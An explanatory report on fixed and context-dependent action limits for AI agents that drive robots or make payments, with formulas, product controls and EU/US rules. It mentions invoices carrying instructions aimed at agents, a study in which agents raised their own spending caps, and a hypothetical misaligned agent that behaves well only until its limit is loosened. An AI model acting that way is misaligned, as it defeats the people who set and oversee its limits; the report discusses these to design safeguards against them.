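# Fixed and context-dependent action limits for AI agents that control machines or money

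## What an action limit is, and how fixed and context-dependent limits differ

An action limit restricts what an AI agent may do. An AI agent is a program, often built on a language model, that acts on the world through machines, accounts or other software. The limit can apply to how large an action is, how fast or how often the agent acts, or how much its actions add up to over a day. Software or hardware enforces the limit before the action takes effect. Speed governors on lorries and daily withdrawal limits on bank cards work the same way and predate AI agents.

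A fixed limit has the same value in every situation, usually the value needed in the worst one. A context-dependent limit changes with the context, meaning the facts that determine how much harm a given action can do in the current situation. A context model reads those facts and sets the limit. It can be a distance sensor with a formula, a statistical model or a language model.

For a mobile robot that carries parts across a factory floor where people walk, the action is its speed, and the context is mainly the distance to the nearest person. For an agent that reads the invoices a company receives and pays them from the company's account, the action is a payment, and the context includes whether anyone ordered the goods, whether the company has already paid, and what the user asked the agent to do.

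Both agents act, which is riskier than giving advice. Someone can review a draft payment, but a sent payment is hard to recover. An article on IET EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, points out that automation also repeats mistakes, so one that hardly matters once becomes an incident when the software applies it to 5,000 tickets.

### From proposal to effect

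Neither agent should control the motor or the bank transfer directly. The agent proposes an action, such as driving at 1.5 m/s or paying a supplier $4,200. Checking software compares the proposal with the limit before the motor controller or payment system receives any command. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, call these steps propose, decide and execute. In their design, the language model chooses from a finite list of action types, a program with no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed choice into a real command.

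The response to a proposal above the limit depends on the action. A robot's controller can reduce a proposed speed of 1.5 m/s to 0.6 m/s, and the robot will still deliver the parts. Paying half an invoice is rarely useful, so a payment check usually refuses the whole sum or refers it to a person. *Agentao* (2026) describes control software for agents that use tools. The software's checks have three results: allow, ask, or deny.

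The check sits outside the model because the model can be persuaded. A stranger who writes an invoice, for example, can include instructions aimed at the agent. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a language model receives its own instructions and untrusted text in one stream, so training can make it better at telling them apart but can never guarantee that it will. A fixed rule in a separate program does not respond to persuasive wording. Their guarantee covers only actions that the rule denies, and only if every action passes through the check. It does not cover harm that an agent does with permitted actions.

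Models also differ widely in how they handle money. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), sellers asked nine times for a second payment for the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. A program that checks for an earlier receipt can catch a repeat charge whichever model the company uses. Making a model state the danger does not seem to help much. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found that trading agents that stated how far a position was from forced closure chose the same position sizes as agents that did not. The researchers concluded that the remedy belongs in the software that handles the orders.

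Separation also helps developers. Comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, enforces its steering and braking limits in a small device between the main computer and the car. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, people can change the neural network without compromising functional safety if they leave that device's code and the driver monitoring alone. Checks can also help an agent complete its tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small rule checks that raised an agent's task success by blocking calls that would have silently corrupted the data the task depended on.

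### One action, the rate of change, and the running total

A per-action limit applies to each action separately. A rate limit bounds how far a command may differ from the previous one, or how many actions the agent may take in a given time. A cumulative limit bounds the total across all actions in a period.

*A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) combines a per-action limit, which keeps each steering command between a smallest and a largest angle, with a rate limit, which keeps each command within a set step of the previous one. The rate limit alone would not be enough. If it allowed half a degree per command and the controller sent 20 commands a second, the wheels could turn 10 degrees in one second. The angle limit caps the total turn because the steering angle is the sum of all the steps so far.

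Payments have no such built-in sum. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe an agent that buys office supplies under a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three purchases of $90 each pass the first limit and together come to $270. A check that handles every purchase separately cannot detect this, however accurate it is, so the software has to carry a running total. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose both kinds of limit for agents that grant refunds or credit:

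v(a) ≤ κ, for each action a

Σ v(a) ≤ K, over all actions in the last Δ hours or days

Here v(a) is the value of the action, κ is a ceiling that depends on the agent and the context, and K is the ceiling on the total. An action above κ goes to a person for approval. If the total exceeds K, the agent can no longer act alone until someone has reviewed it. The moving window prevents an agent from spending the full amount just before midnight and again just after, as it could with a limit per calendar day.

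A cumulative limit is reliable only if its ledger counts the right payments. In *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, the daily total counts only payments that have gone through, so abandoned requests do not use up the budget. But this leaves out payments still under way, so two simultaneous requests could each fit within the remaining budget and together exceed it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, deals with this by reserving the money first. It keeps the reservation once a signed transaction has left the system, because the agent could still send it. Neither ledger helps when one party appears under several names or accounts, a weakness that Kurady and colleagues acknowledge in their own design.

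They also show that the timing of the check matters. In their insurance example, software compares $210,000 of past losses with a $250,000 threshold for referral to a manager and lets the case through. Another $75,000 claim then arrives, but the comparison is not repeated.

### Three designs as formulas

Write c for the context and safe(c) for the largest action that is acceptably safe in that context. The context model does not have c itself, only an estimate of it, ĉ. The three basic designs are then:

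Fixed limit: L = the lowest value of safe(c) over all contexts c

Context-dependent limit: L = safe(ĉ)

Context-dependent limit with an outer cap M: L = the smaller of safe(ĉ) and M

The outer cap is a fixed limit that applies even when the context-dependent limit inside it would allow more. It has to be higher than the worst-case value, or the design becomes a fixed limit.

For the robot, safe(c) follows from its stopping distance. Suppose it drives at speed v towards a person who walks towards it at speed h. It covers vT while its controls react for a time T, and v²/2a while it brakes at a rate a. The person covers h(T + v/a) in the same time. All of this, plus an allowance C for sensing error, has to fit into the distance d between them. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

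safe(d) = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − h

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses a speed limit computed from these quantities. The distance calculation behind it comes from the industrial robot standard ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the standard's 2025 edition places this calculation in a normative annex. The classical calculation assumes that the person keeps walking at a constant speed and that the gap is smallest only after the robot has stopped. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes these assumptions as conservative.

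As an illustration, let the robot brake at 2 m/s² after 0.1 s, let the person walk at 1.6 m/s, and let the allowance be 0.2 m. If half a metre is the closest anyone comes, the designs give these limits in metres per second:

| Distance to the nearest person | Fixed limit | Context-dependent limit | With an outer cap of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 m | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
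| 2 m | 0.15 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 4 m | 0.15 | 2.42 | 1.20 |

The fixed limit keeps the robot moving very slowly even when nobody is within four metres, so the robot gets less work done than it could.

Robot cells with a laser scanner often use a simpler form of the capped design. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot stops when a person enters an inner zone and runs at its nominal speed when the outer zone is clear. Between the two, its speed rises linearly with the person's distance. The nominal speed is the outer cap. *ActGov* (2026) applies the same structure to software agents by running an action only if it lies inside a baseline permission and breaks no context-dependent rule.

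A limit set strictly for the worst case is often zero. In the example above, the safe speed reaches zero when the person is 0.36 m away. For money, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare an agent that has to refund someone with an agent that has to summarise an inbox. The summary justifies no payment, so a fixed rule for a general-purpose agent must either forbid the refund or allow money to be stolen during the summary task. People who set fixed limits avoid this problem by restricting the contexts the agent can face, for instance by fencing off the robot or using an agent that can only pay invoices, or by accepting a bounded harm. For example, the robot standard's "power and force limiting" lets a robot touch a person, but only at a speed that keeps the energy of the contact below a threshold.

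Sapien, a system from Google, uses context-dependent limits. A language model reads the user's request and writes the limits for that one task before the agent opens any outside material. For the refund, these limits let the agent pay only a sender who appears in the past week's transactions, and only an amount that appears there.

A context model can make a false permission, where it estimates the context to be safer than it is, so that safe(ĉ) is larger than safe(c). A needless restriction is the opposite error, which makes the limit too tight. If the scanner reports 4 m when the person is 1 m away, the resulting false permission lets the robot drive at 2.42 m/s where 0.61 m/s is safe. The cap in the table would reduce that to 1.2 m/s, still about twice the safe speed. Language models can also produce false permissions. Tiffany and colleagues note that a vague request leads to broad rules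 that may permit harmful actions. Designers add margins for such errors, such as the 2 cm each for sensing and robot position in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026). They also add a fallback limit for readings that are missing, stale or doubtful.

### Readings that tighten and readings that loosen

Some context readings can only lower an existing limit, while others can raise it. Suppose the invoice agent may pay up to $5,000 per invoice, and the checking software lowers this to zero when it finds a receipt for the same invoice. If the software misses the receipt, the company pays twice, but it would have done so without the check. Suppose instead that the software raises the limit to $20,000 when a language model judges an invoice to be urgent and genuine. If that judgement is wrong, the company can lose $15,000 more than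 it could have without the model. A reading that can raise a limit therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that can only lower it, which may stop legitimate payments but doesn't increase the maximum loss.

Cars provide examples of both kinds of limit. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) sets a fixed limit on sideways acceleration (how hard the car may corner) but replaces it with a lower one on slippery roads, where the friction coefficient is 0.285 or less. A proposal to amend the United Nations steering rule would instead raise the limit in good conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, it let cars corner at up to 4 m/s² at moderate speeds if there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4 °C. A faulty rain reading would then allow harder cornering on a wet road. The UN working group was divided on the proposal in 2020,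 and the Dutch expert opposed a revised version in 2021, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs.

The way software combines rules also determines whether adding one can tighten or loosen a limit. If an action must satisfy every rule, the lowest limit applies, and an added rule can only tighten it. AESP approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so the highest limit applies, and an added policy can only loosen it. To compensate, AESP requires a person to authorise every change that broadens what an agent may do. Agentao orders its rules to guard against accidental loosening. Outright prohibitions come first, and a broad permission should not override a restriction written for the task.

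### "Fixed" depends on the unit

A limit can be fixed when expressed as one quantity and context-dependent when expressed as another. The relations in *Safe and Efficient Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) imply that, for a car with wheelbase W at speed v, a limit A on sideways acceleration allows a steering angle of up to about arctan(WA/v²). With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a constant acceleration limit of 3 m/s², the car may steer up to 4.6 degrees at 36 km/h but only half a degree at 108 km/h.

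In finance, a limit that looks constant can hide a growing risk. Leverage is the size of a position relative to the trader's own money, and at constant leverage the risk rises and falls with market volatility. The trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied kept a median leverage of 5.0 across a 5.7-fold spread in volatility. To hold the risk constant, they would have had to reduce leverage as volatility rose. In the simpler case of the invoice agent, AESP can refuse any payment that would take the account below a set balance. This rule contains a single fixed number, but the largest payment it permits shrinks as the account empties.

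It makes sense to fix the limit in the unit closest to the harm. For openpilot, the harm is a swerve that the driver cannot correct in time, so comma.ai's *Safety* page expresses the steering limit as the time the car takes to move one metre sideways at maximum actuation, which is 0.9 seconds. But the software needs a measurement to apply such a limit to a command. If the speedometer reads too low, the software permits too large a steering angle, even though the limit looks fixed.

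## What current rules and products require

Companies that let AI agents trade or pay mostly use fixed dollar limits. The customer or developer sets the limit, and a server outside the agent enforces it. Some products add a context-dependent limit, which can usually only stop the agent or narrow what it may do. EU financial law relies more on context-dependent limits. It requires trading firms to adjust their limits to market conditions, and it lets payment companies skip a security check on larger payments if their fraud rate is low. Rules and product manuals show what firms do, but they are not evidence that the limits prevent losses.

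### Dollar caps on trades and payments

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has let customers connect AI agents to their accounts since June 2026. It announced Agent Controls on 11 November, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). A customer can set a maximum for each order and another for all orders in the past 24 hours. According to Coinbase's documentation, there is no cap by default.

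The server values an order, excluding fees, when the agent submits it. A market order, which trades at whatever price is available, can therefore cost more than the cap. For purchases, customers can avoid this by having the agent specify the amount to spend. If a cap applies and the server cannot value an order, it refuses the order, which amounts to a fallback limit of zero.

The caps never block cancelling an order or closing a position. This exemption makes sense because blocking those actions could trap the customer in a losing trade, but it means the daily cap does not cover everything the agent trades. Conversions and transfers between the customer's own portfolios are also exempt.

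The third control, auto-stop, depends on the portfolio's value. According to The Paypers, the customer chooses a percentage loss, and if the portfolio falls by more than that, the agent cannot trade until the customer turns trading back on in the app. The portfolio's value can only tighten the limit. At a threshold of 5%, a $10,000 portfolio has already lost $500 when trading stops, and whatever the agent still holds can keep losing value.

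Agents can also buy market data through Coinbase, with a limit of 5 USDC per payment (USDC is a digital token worth about one dollar). The agent can set a lower limit on a request but cannot raise the 5 USDC limit. Coinbase warns that its servers do not enforce a research budget written into the agent's instructions.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells similar controls to developers who build agents. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a service through which agents pay for data and online tools. Before an agent can pay, the developer's software must open a payment session. Each session must have an expiry time of between 15 and 480 minutes, but a budget is optional, according to AWS's interface reference. A developer can therefore limit the agent's time without limiting its spending. AWS denies further payments once the session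 expires or the agent reaches any budget set. In the example in AWS's *Create a payment session*, the session lasts an hour and allows $100 in total.

Card networks attach the limit to a particular purchase. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes for no more than $100. Visa's network then checks the agent's purchase against that instruction in real time. The required fields in Visa's developer documentation include a maximum amount, above which Visa declines the payment, and an expiry time for the permission. The limit is therefore fixed for each instruction but can change between instructions. Because the customer can state the amount directly, a false permission is less likely than with Sapien's limits, which a model writes.

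Visa released its framework for payments by AI agents on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The framework requires a company that offers agent payments to register with Visa, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match what the customer delegated, and keep records, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Goodwin reports that Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. Mastercard says its product Agent Pay for Machines lets organisations set spending limits that software enforces.

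Enforcing limits before payment matters because customers may have little recourse afterwards. Goodwin explains that under the US law on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent then did something the consumer never intended. However, a spending limit does not prevent a bad purchase below the limit. Goodwin gives the example of an agent booking a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

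### Limits that depend on what the agent has already done

A separate AWS product checks agents' requests at a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, developers can write the rules in code or plain English. Software translates the English into code and looks for rules that are too loose or too strict. Developers can therefore correct a rule before it takes effect, which is harder when a language model writes new limits for each task.

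These rules can also take account of earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that require an earlier approval, count how often the agent has acted, or add up amounts, over a window of up to 24 hours. The thresholds are fixed, but whether the agent may act depends on its history. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article, applies them to a hypothetical agent that trades for a private bank's clients:

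- The agent may trade up to $60,000 in one session.
- A trade above $25,000 needs an adviser's approval, and each approval covers one trade.
- The agent must have fetched a market price within the last 30 seconds.
- After 15 minutes without contact with the adviser, the agent can read data but can no longer trade.

The last two rules tighten the limit when information is old or the supervisor is absent. Both depend only on when something last happened, which software can record reliably, so they don't require an estimate of how dangerous a trade is.

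The running total is less reliable. The code that HKU SPACE prints for the $60,000 limit adds up the agent's requests for market prices instead of its trades, so it would not enforce the limit that the article describes. The total also covers only one session. AWS warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count. To limit a client's losses for the day, a bank needs a total that carries over between sessions.

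### Rules for trading firms

Securities regulators required limits on automated orders long before AI agents traded. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker must enforce a cumulative limit by blocking orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. It must also apply checks, mostly to individual orders, that reject any order that is too large, too far from a sensible price or an apparent duplicate.

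The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker chooses thresholds that are "appropriate" and must review its controls regularly. An agent that trades shares through a broker faces the same controls as a human customer, because they apply to orders regardless of who or what produced them.

In the EU, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6 requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to set price limits for orders, maximum order values and volumes, and a maximum number of messages to the trading venue. Firms must also count how often a strategy has run and automatically switch it off after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Each firm chooses its own values for these limits.

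RTS 6 requires more adjustment to context than the US rule does. Firms must adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity change, because the same order moves the price more in a thin market. If a firm allows orders of €1 million in a busy market and the volume on offer near the current price then halves, it should lower its limit. If its software overestimates the remaining liquidity, it will allow orders that are too large. A maximum order value limits the size of those orders if the firm keeps it constant. Exchanges also set their own price bands.

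### A limit that rises when fraud is low

EU payment law contains a context-dependent limit. Customers normally have to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Under a 2018 regulation on strong customer authentication, a payment provider may skip this step for payments up to a published limit that depends on its own fraud rate. This rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days.

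| Largest payment without strong authentication | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can use the exemption for payments up to €250. If its rate falls to 0.01%, the limit rises to €500, the maximum. This limit can determine how much an AI agent may pay without involving the customer.

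The fraud rate describes the provider's payments as a whole, so the regulation adds a check on each payment. The provider may not use the exemption if it detects abnormal spending, an unusual device or location, malware, or a known pattern of fraud. This check can only tighten the limit, whereas the fraud rate, which is measured over a longer period, can also loosen it.

A provider loses an exemption level only after its fraud rate has exceeded the threshold for two consecutive quarters, and it can regain the level after one quarter at or below it. If a new type of fraud appears, such as one that exploits AI agents, the provider can therefore keep the higher exemption amount for months after its measured fraud rate has passed the threshold.

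These thresholds have applied since September 2019. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace the directive the thresholds are based on. The agreement includes a transition period, so the thresholds should stay in force until new technical standards replace them.

### Who may change a limit

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have raised their own spending caps in tests, so an agent must not be able to change its own limits.

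At Coinbase, an agent can read its limits, but The Paypers reports that only the account holder can change them, after logging in with a password and a second factor. According to its documentation, Visa requires an updated instruction with new verification data before a spending limit changes. US brokers must generally keep direct and exclusive control of their market access controls, so a customer cannot loosen them. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

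AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* describes one role that opens payment sessions and sets their budgets but cannot pay, and another that pays but cannot open sessions. A program with both roles could exceed its budget by opening a new session with a larger one. The separation works only if the agent cannot otherwise obtain the role that opens sessions.

When a developer adds or updates one of AWS's history-based rules, open sessions end and new ones start with an empty history. Tightening a daily limit at noon would therefore erase the morning's total unless the developer keeps a separate ledger.

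| Control | What is fixed | What varies | Who may change it | Where it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agent Controls | Caps per order and per 24 hours, loss percentage | Trading stops after a large enough loss | Account holder | Coinbase's servers |
| AWS payment session | Expiry time, optional budget | Budget left in the session | Role that opens sessions | AWS's payment service |
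| AWS history-based rules | Thresholds and time windows | Permission, according to earlier actions | Administrator of the rules | Gateway between agent and tools |
| Visa purchase instruction | Amount and end time | Amount from one instruction to the next | Customer, with verification | Visa's network |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Duty to have pre-set thresholds | Thresholds from one broker or customer to another | Broker | Broker's systems, before the order reaches the market |
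| EU RTS 6 | Types of control a firm must have | Risk limits, with price and liquidity | Trading firm | Firm's systems, before the order reaches the market |
| EU fraud-rate exemption | Fraud-rate steps, €500 maximum | Exempt amount, with the provider's fraud rate | EU lawmakers and regulators | Payment provider |

### Proposals for a static ceiling and a price on each action

A 2026 proposal by Aldridge and Krawciw keeps a trading agent's limits separate from the AI model's confidence. Pre-trade controls set the hard outer limit, and the agent is switched off when confidence is low. Aldridge and Krawciw prefer a confidence measure taken from inside the model to the model's stated confidence, which they consider biased. An overconfident model may therefore keep trading when it should stop, but its confidence does not raise the limit on its trades.

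A ceiling does not show how an agent behaves below it. Aldridge and Krawciw give the example of a simulated trading program whose positions cannot exceed 1.5 units in either direction. Partway through, they make the program react six times as strongly to trading costs. Every position stays within the limit, but the program now reaches it in a quarter of periods, when before it almost never did. A monitor that can rerun the program's decisions with different costs raises an alarm after 7 periods, while one with access only to the costs and decisions takes 55. The data are synthetic, so the delays would differ in a real market, but the example shows why a firm might want a monitor as well as a ceiling.

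The other proposal puts a price on each action. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), Chen borrows from insurance, where a company sets money aside for the losses it may have to cover. Before an agent acts, software calculates a toll, a cautious estimate of how much worse the action could turn out than a safe substitute. For a large refund, the substitute is a draft that waits for a person's approval. The agent may act if the toll fits into the remaining reserve, and the software then deducts it:

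allow action a if toll(a) ≤ R, then set R to R − toll(a)

If an agent has a reserve of $1,000 and each refund carries a toll of $300, the agent can grant three refunds. The fourth becomes a draft because only $100 is left. The toll can vary with the action and the current state of the database or account, but the initial reserve limits the sum of the tolls. If the software sets the tolls too low, actual losses can exceed the reserve.

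Payments up to a fixed monetary cap carry no toll. Chen keeps this cap constant even when the reserve is large, so that large refunds are not classed as low-risk just because the budget is generous. But many small refunds could then add up without using any of the reserve, unless the software detects that they are parts of one larger payment. Chen cites a companion paper for a proof that splitting an action within one budget does not help.

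The reserve is hard to choose in advance. Across four test environments, including database changes, customer refunds and airline bookings, the reserve needed to allow half of the agent's consequential actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 in Chen's units. A reserve that suits one kind of work could block nearly all actions in another, or hardly restrict them.

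## Theory: what a fixed limit costs and when a context-dependent one is better

A fixed limit blocks useful work in situations where a higher limit would have been safe. A context-dependent limit can recover some of that work, but it risks allowing a higher limit when it is unsafe. How rare these errors must be depends largely on what the agent does when its limit is too high. If the agent can influence how the context is read, the context-dependent limit may be no better than a fixed one.

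### Measuring the cost

Let V(L, c) be the expected value of letting the agent act under limit L in context c, after subtracting expected harm. Let L*(c) be the limit with the highest value in that context. The cost of the fixed limit L is the average difference between the two:

cost of L = E[V(L*(c), c) − V(L, c)]

A company can recover part of the loss from a fixed limit without modeling context. If it set the limit for the worst case, the limit may be lower than the one that works best on average, and raising it recovers that part. Only closing the remaining gap, between the best single limit and the best limit for each context, requires a context model.

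Operations researchers use a related measure, which Bertsimas and Sim introduced in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The price of robustness is the value a planner gives up by using a robust plan instead of one that assumes everything goes as expected. A robust plan still works when uncertain quantities, such as prices or travel times, turn out badly. In their method, the planner chooses a number Γ, the "uncertainty budget", and protects the plan against any Γ of these quantities taking their worst values together.

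Suppose the invoice agent pays 20 invoices a day and the company can afford to lose $15,000 in a day. The limit has to be $750 per invoice if all 20 could be false, but it can be $5,000 if at most three could be. The higher limit is safe only if false invoices don't arrive together, and one fraudster could send ten at once.

The price of robustness compares the cautious plan with an optimistic one, which may be unsafe, whereas the cost of a fixed limit compares the fixed limit with the best limit for each context. That benchmark is the most that a perfect context model could achieve.

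Both measures have to include the changes in behaviour that a limit causes. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) models organisations that buy electricity for local customers. As the uncertainty budget grows, the explicit charge for bad market prices first rises and then falls, because the cautious plan trades less on the market. The study measures the total premium separately, since a lower explicit charge does not mean that caution has become cheap. Counting the payments that a limit blocks can mislead in the same way. If employees learn that the agent cannot pay large invoices, they stop sending it those invoices, and the number of blocked payments falls even though the agent still does not do that work.

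### When adjusting the limit does not improve the guarantee

Marandi and den Hertog proved in 2018 that adjusting a plan to events does not improve its worst case if each constraint has its own source of uncertainty and certain convexity conditions hold. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) builds on this result and studies the gap between fixed and adjustable plans that appears when the uncertainties are linked.

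Two robots can each move 10 parts an hour when nobody is near and 2 when someone is. A fixed limit has to be safe when someone is near, so it holds them to 4 parts an hour in total. If a person could be standing beside each robot, a context-dependent limit also guarantees only 4. If there is only one person in the building, the robots cannot both have someone nearby at the same time, so at least one can always run fast and the context-dependent limit guarantees 12.

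The theorem is about guaranteed output, not average output. Even if two people work in the building, they are not always beside the robots, and whenever both are away the context-dependent limit allows 20 parts an hour. A company that cares about its yearly output may therefore have a strong reason to buy a context model, though a company that cares only about its worst hour may have none.

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports that, for one class of two-stage problems, a fixed robust solution comes within a factor of two of a fully adjustable one if the uncertainty is symmetric. According to the survey, adjustable plans should still do substantially better in problems with many periods. The symmetry condition also fits most action limits poorly, because an agent typically faces many harmless situations and a few very harmful ones.

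A limit with a few levels can recover much of what a fixed limit loses. *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization* (2017) tests plans that prepare several solutions in advance and pick one once the uncertain values are known. In a shortest-path problem, two prepared solutions were about 8.3% better than one, while ten were only about 0.1% better than eight. This favours limits with a few levels, such as the zones around a robot, which are also easier to test than a continuous formula. But *Finite adaptability in two-stage robust optimization* (2023) shows by counterexample that adding prepared solutions may not approach the fully adjustable result unless the problem meets a continuity condition.

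### The break-even rule

The invoice agent shows how accurate a context model has to be. Suppose invoices above $5,000 go to an employee, who spends $2 worth of time on each and catches the false ones. The company considers letting the agent pay larger invoices alone whenever a context model judges them genuine. The calculation needs these quantities:

- p is the share of cases that are safe, here genuine invoices.
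- β is the needless-restriction rate, the share of safe cases that the model reads as dangerous.
- α is the false-permission rate, the share of dangerous cases that the model reads as safe.
- g is the gain from the looser limit in a safe case.
- q is the chance that the agent misuses the extra room in a dangerous case, here by paying a false invoice.
- h is the harm if it does.

The company gains g when a case is safe and the model recognises it, which happens in a share p(1−β) of all cases. It loses h when a case is dangerous, the model misses it and the agent misuses the room. If the two errors are independent, this happens in a share (1−p)αq. The average gain per case is therefore:

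p(1−β)g − (1−p)αqh

The looser limit pays only if this is positive, which means that:

α < p(1−β)g / ((1−p)qh)

Suppose 95% of the large invoices are genuine, the needless-restriction rate is 10%, the gain is $2 and the harm is $10,000. The fixed limit then costs $1.90 per invoice, which a perfect context model would save. Needless restrictions reduce that saving to $1.71. The table gives the highest false-permission rate at which the company still breaks even. The last column gives the number of false invoices in a row the model would have to catch in a test to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than that.

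| Chance that the agent pays a false invoice (q) | Highest tolerable false-permission rate | Test cases without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 8 |
| 5% | 6.8% | 43 |
| 20% | 1.7% | 174 |
| 100% | 0.34% | 875 |

A mediocre context model is therefore acceptable if the agent is careful. If the agent always pays, the model must miss no more than about one false invoice in 290. To collect 875 false invoices for testing from ordinary business, the company would have to examine about 17,500 large invoices. It could write false invoices itself, but fraudsters may write different ones.

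The share of dangerous cases can also change once the limit is looser. If fraudsters notice the change and double the share of false invoices from 5% to 10%, the threshold at q = 5% falls from 6.8% to 3.2%. A threshold calculated from last year's invoices is therefore too high if the new limit attracts more fraud.

The company may not need a context model if its agent rarely pays false invoices. When q, the share of false invoices the agent pays, is below 0.38%, a fixed loose limit beats the strict one because the expected loss of (1−p)qh is less than the $1.90 it saves. A context model can still improve on the loose limit by catching some of the remaining fraud. But when q is below about 0.04%, the model's needless restrictions cost more than the fraud it prevents.

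### Errors with a shared cause

The calculation so far assumes that the context model and the agent make mistakes independently, but often they won't. If both read the same fake invoice, wording that leads one to wrongly accept it as genuine may mislead the other too. The rule should then replace q with the chance that the agent misuses the room given that the context model has already made a false permission.

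Suppose that 30% of false permissions come from invoices that also fool the agent every time, and that the agent pays 5% of the rest. The chance that the agent pays a falsely permitted invoice is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%, and the tolerable false-permission rate falls from 6.8% to 1.0%.

Even a weak link can cancel the benefit. If both error rates are 5%, independent errors coincide in 0.25% of dangerous cases, and the looser limit pays. It stops paying when they coincide in 0.34%. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the share is:

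αq + ρ√(α(1−α)q(1−q))

The break-even correlation is only about 0.02. Testing the agent and the context model separately would not reveal even a large correlation, so the company has to test them together on the same dangerous cases. It can also reduce the correlation by reading the context from a source that the invoice's author cannot write to, such as the company's own purchase orders.

A misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from its user's, could create the link deliberately by behaving well while the limit is tight and misusing the extra room only after a false permission. The q measured under a tight limit would then be low, even though the chance of misuse after a false permission would be close to 100%.

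### Why a cap can be the best rule for a biased agent

The break-even rule represents the agent's behaviour as one probability. Economists have a more detailed theory of the same problem, called delegation theory. A principal, such as a company owner, relies on an agent who knows more about the situation but wants something different. The principal cannot pay the agent for restraint and can only choose which actions to permit. Holmström first analysed the problem in 1977.

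More freedom lets an agent use its knowledge, but also lets it act on its bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies this trade-off to AI. If the agent's values differ from the principal's, they must still be nearly aligned for the principal to be willing to delegate every decision. For a particular set of decisions, the principal can compare expected values, and delegating to a capable but misaligned agent can have a higher expected value than delegating to an aligned but less capable one.

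In the standard example, the right action s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows s but prefers s + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and s. Suppose the agent buys equipment, 1 stands for $10,000, and b is 0.1. The right amount to spend is then between $0 and $10,000, and the agent always wants to spend $1,000 too much.

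Without a limit, the loss is b², or 0.01. With a cap A, the agent spends s + b if the cap allows it and A otherwise. The cap binds when s lies between A − b and 1. In those cases the agent spends the same amount whatever s is, so the principal should set that amount to the average of s across them:

A = ((A − b) + 1)/2, which gives A = 1 − b

The best cap is therefore $9,000. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general version of this condition: the cap should be the principal's favourite action, on average, across the states in which it binds. In the uniform case, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, derive the expected value of any cap for an AI agent. For a cap above b, their formula corresponds to this loss:

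Ab² + (1 − A)³/3 − 2b³/3

At the best cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.00867 for b = 0.1. The typical (root-mean-square) error falls from $1,000 without a cap to $931 with one. The gain is small because the cap doesn't reduce overspending on cheaper purchases. A principal who ignored the agent's knowledge and always spent $5,000 would have a far larger loss of 0.083.

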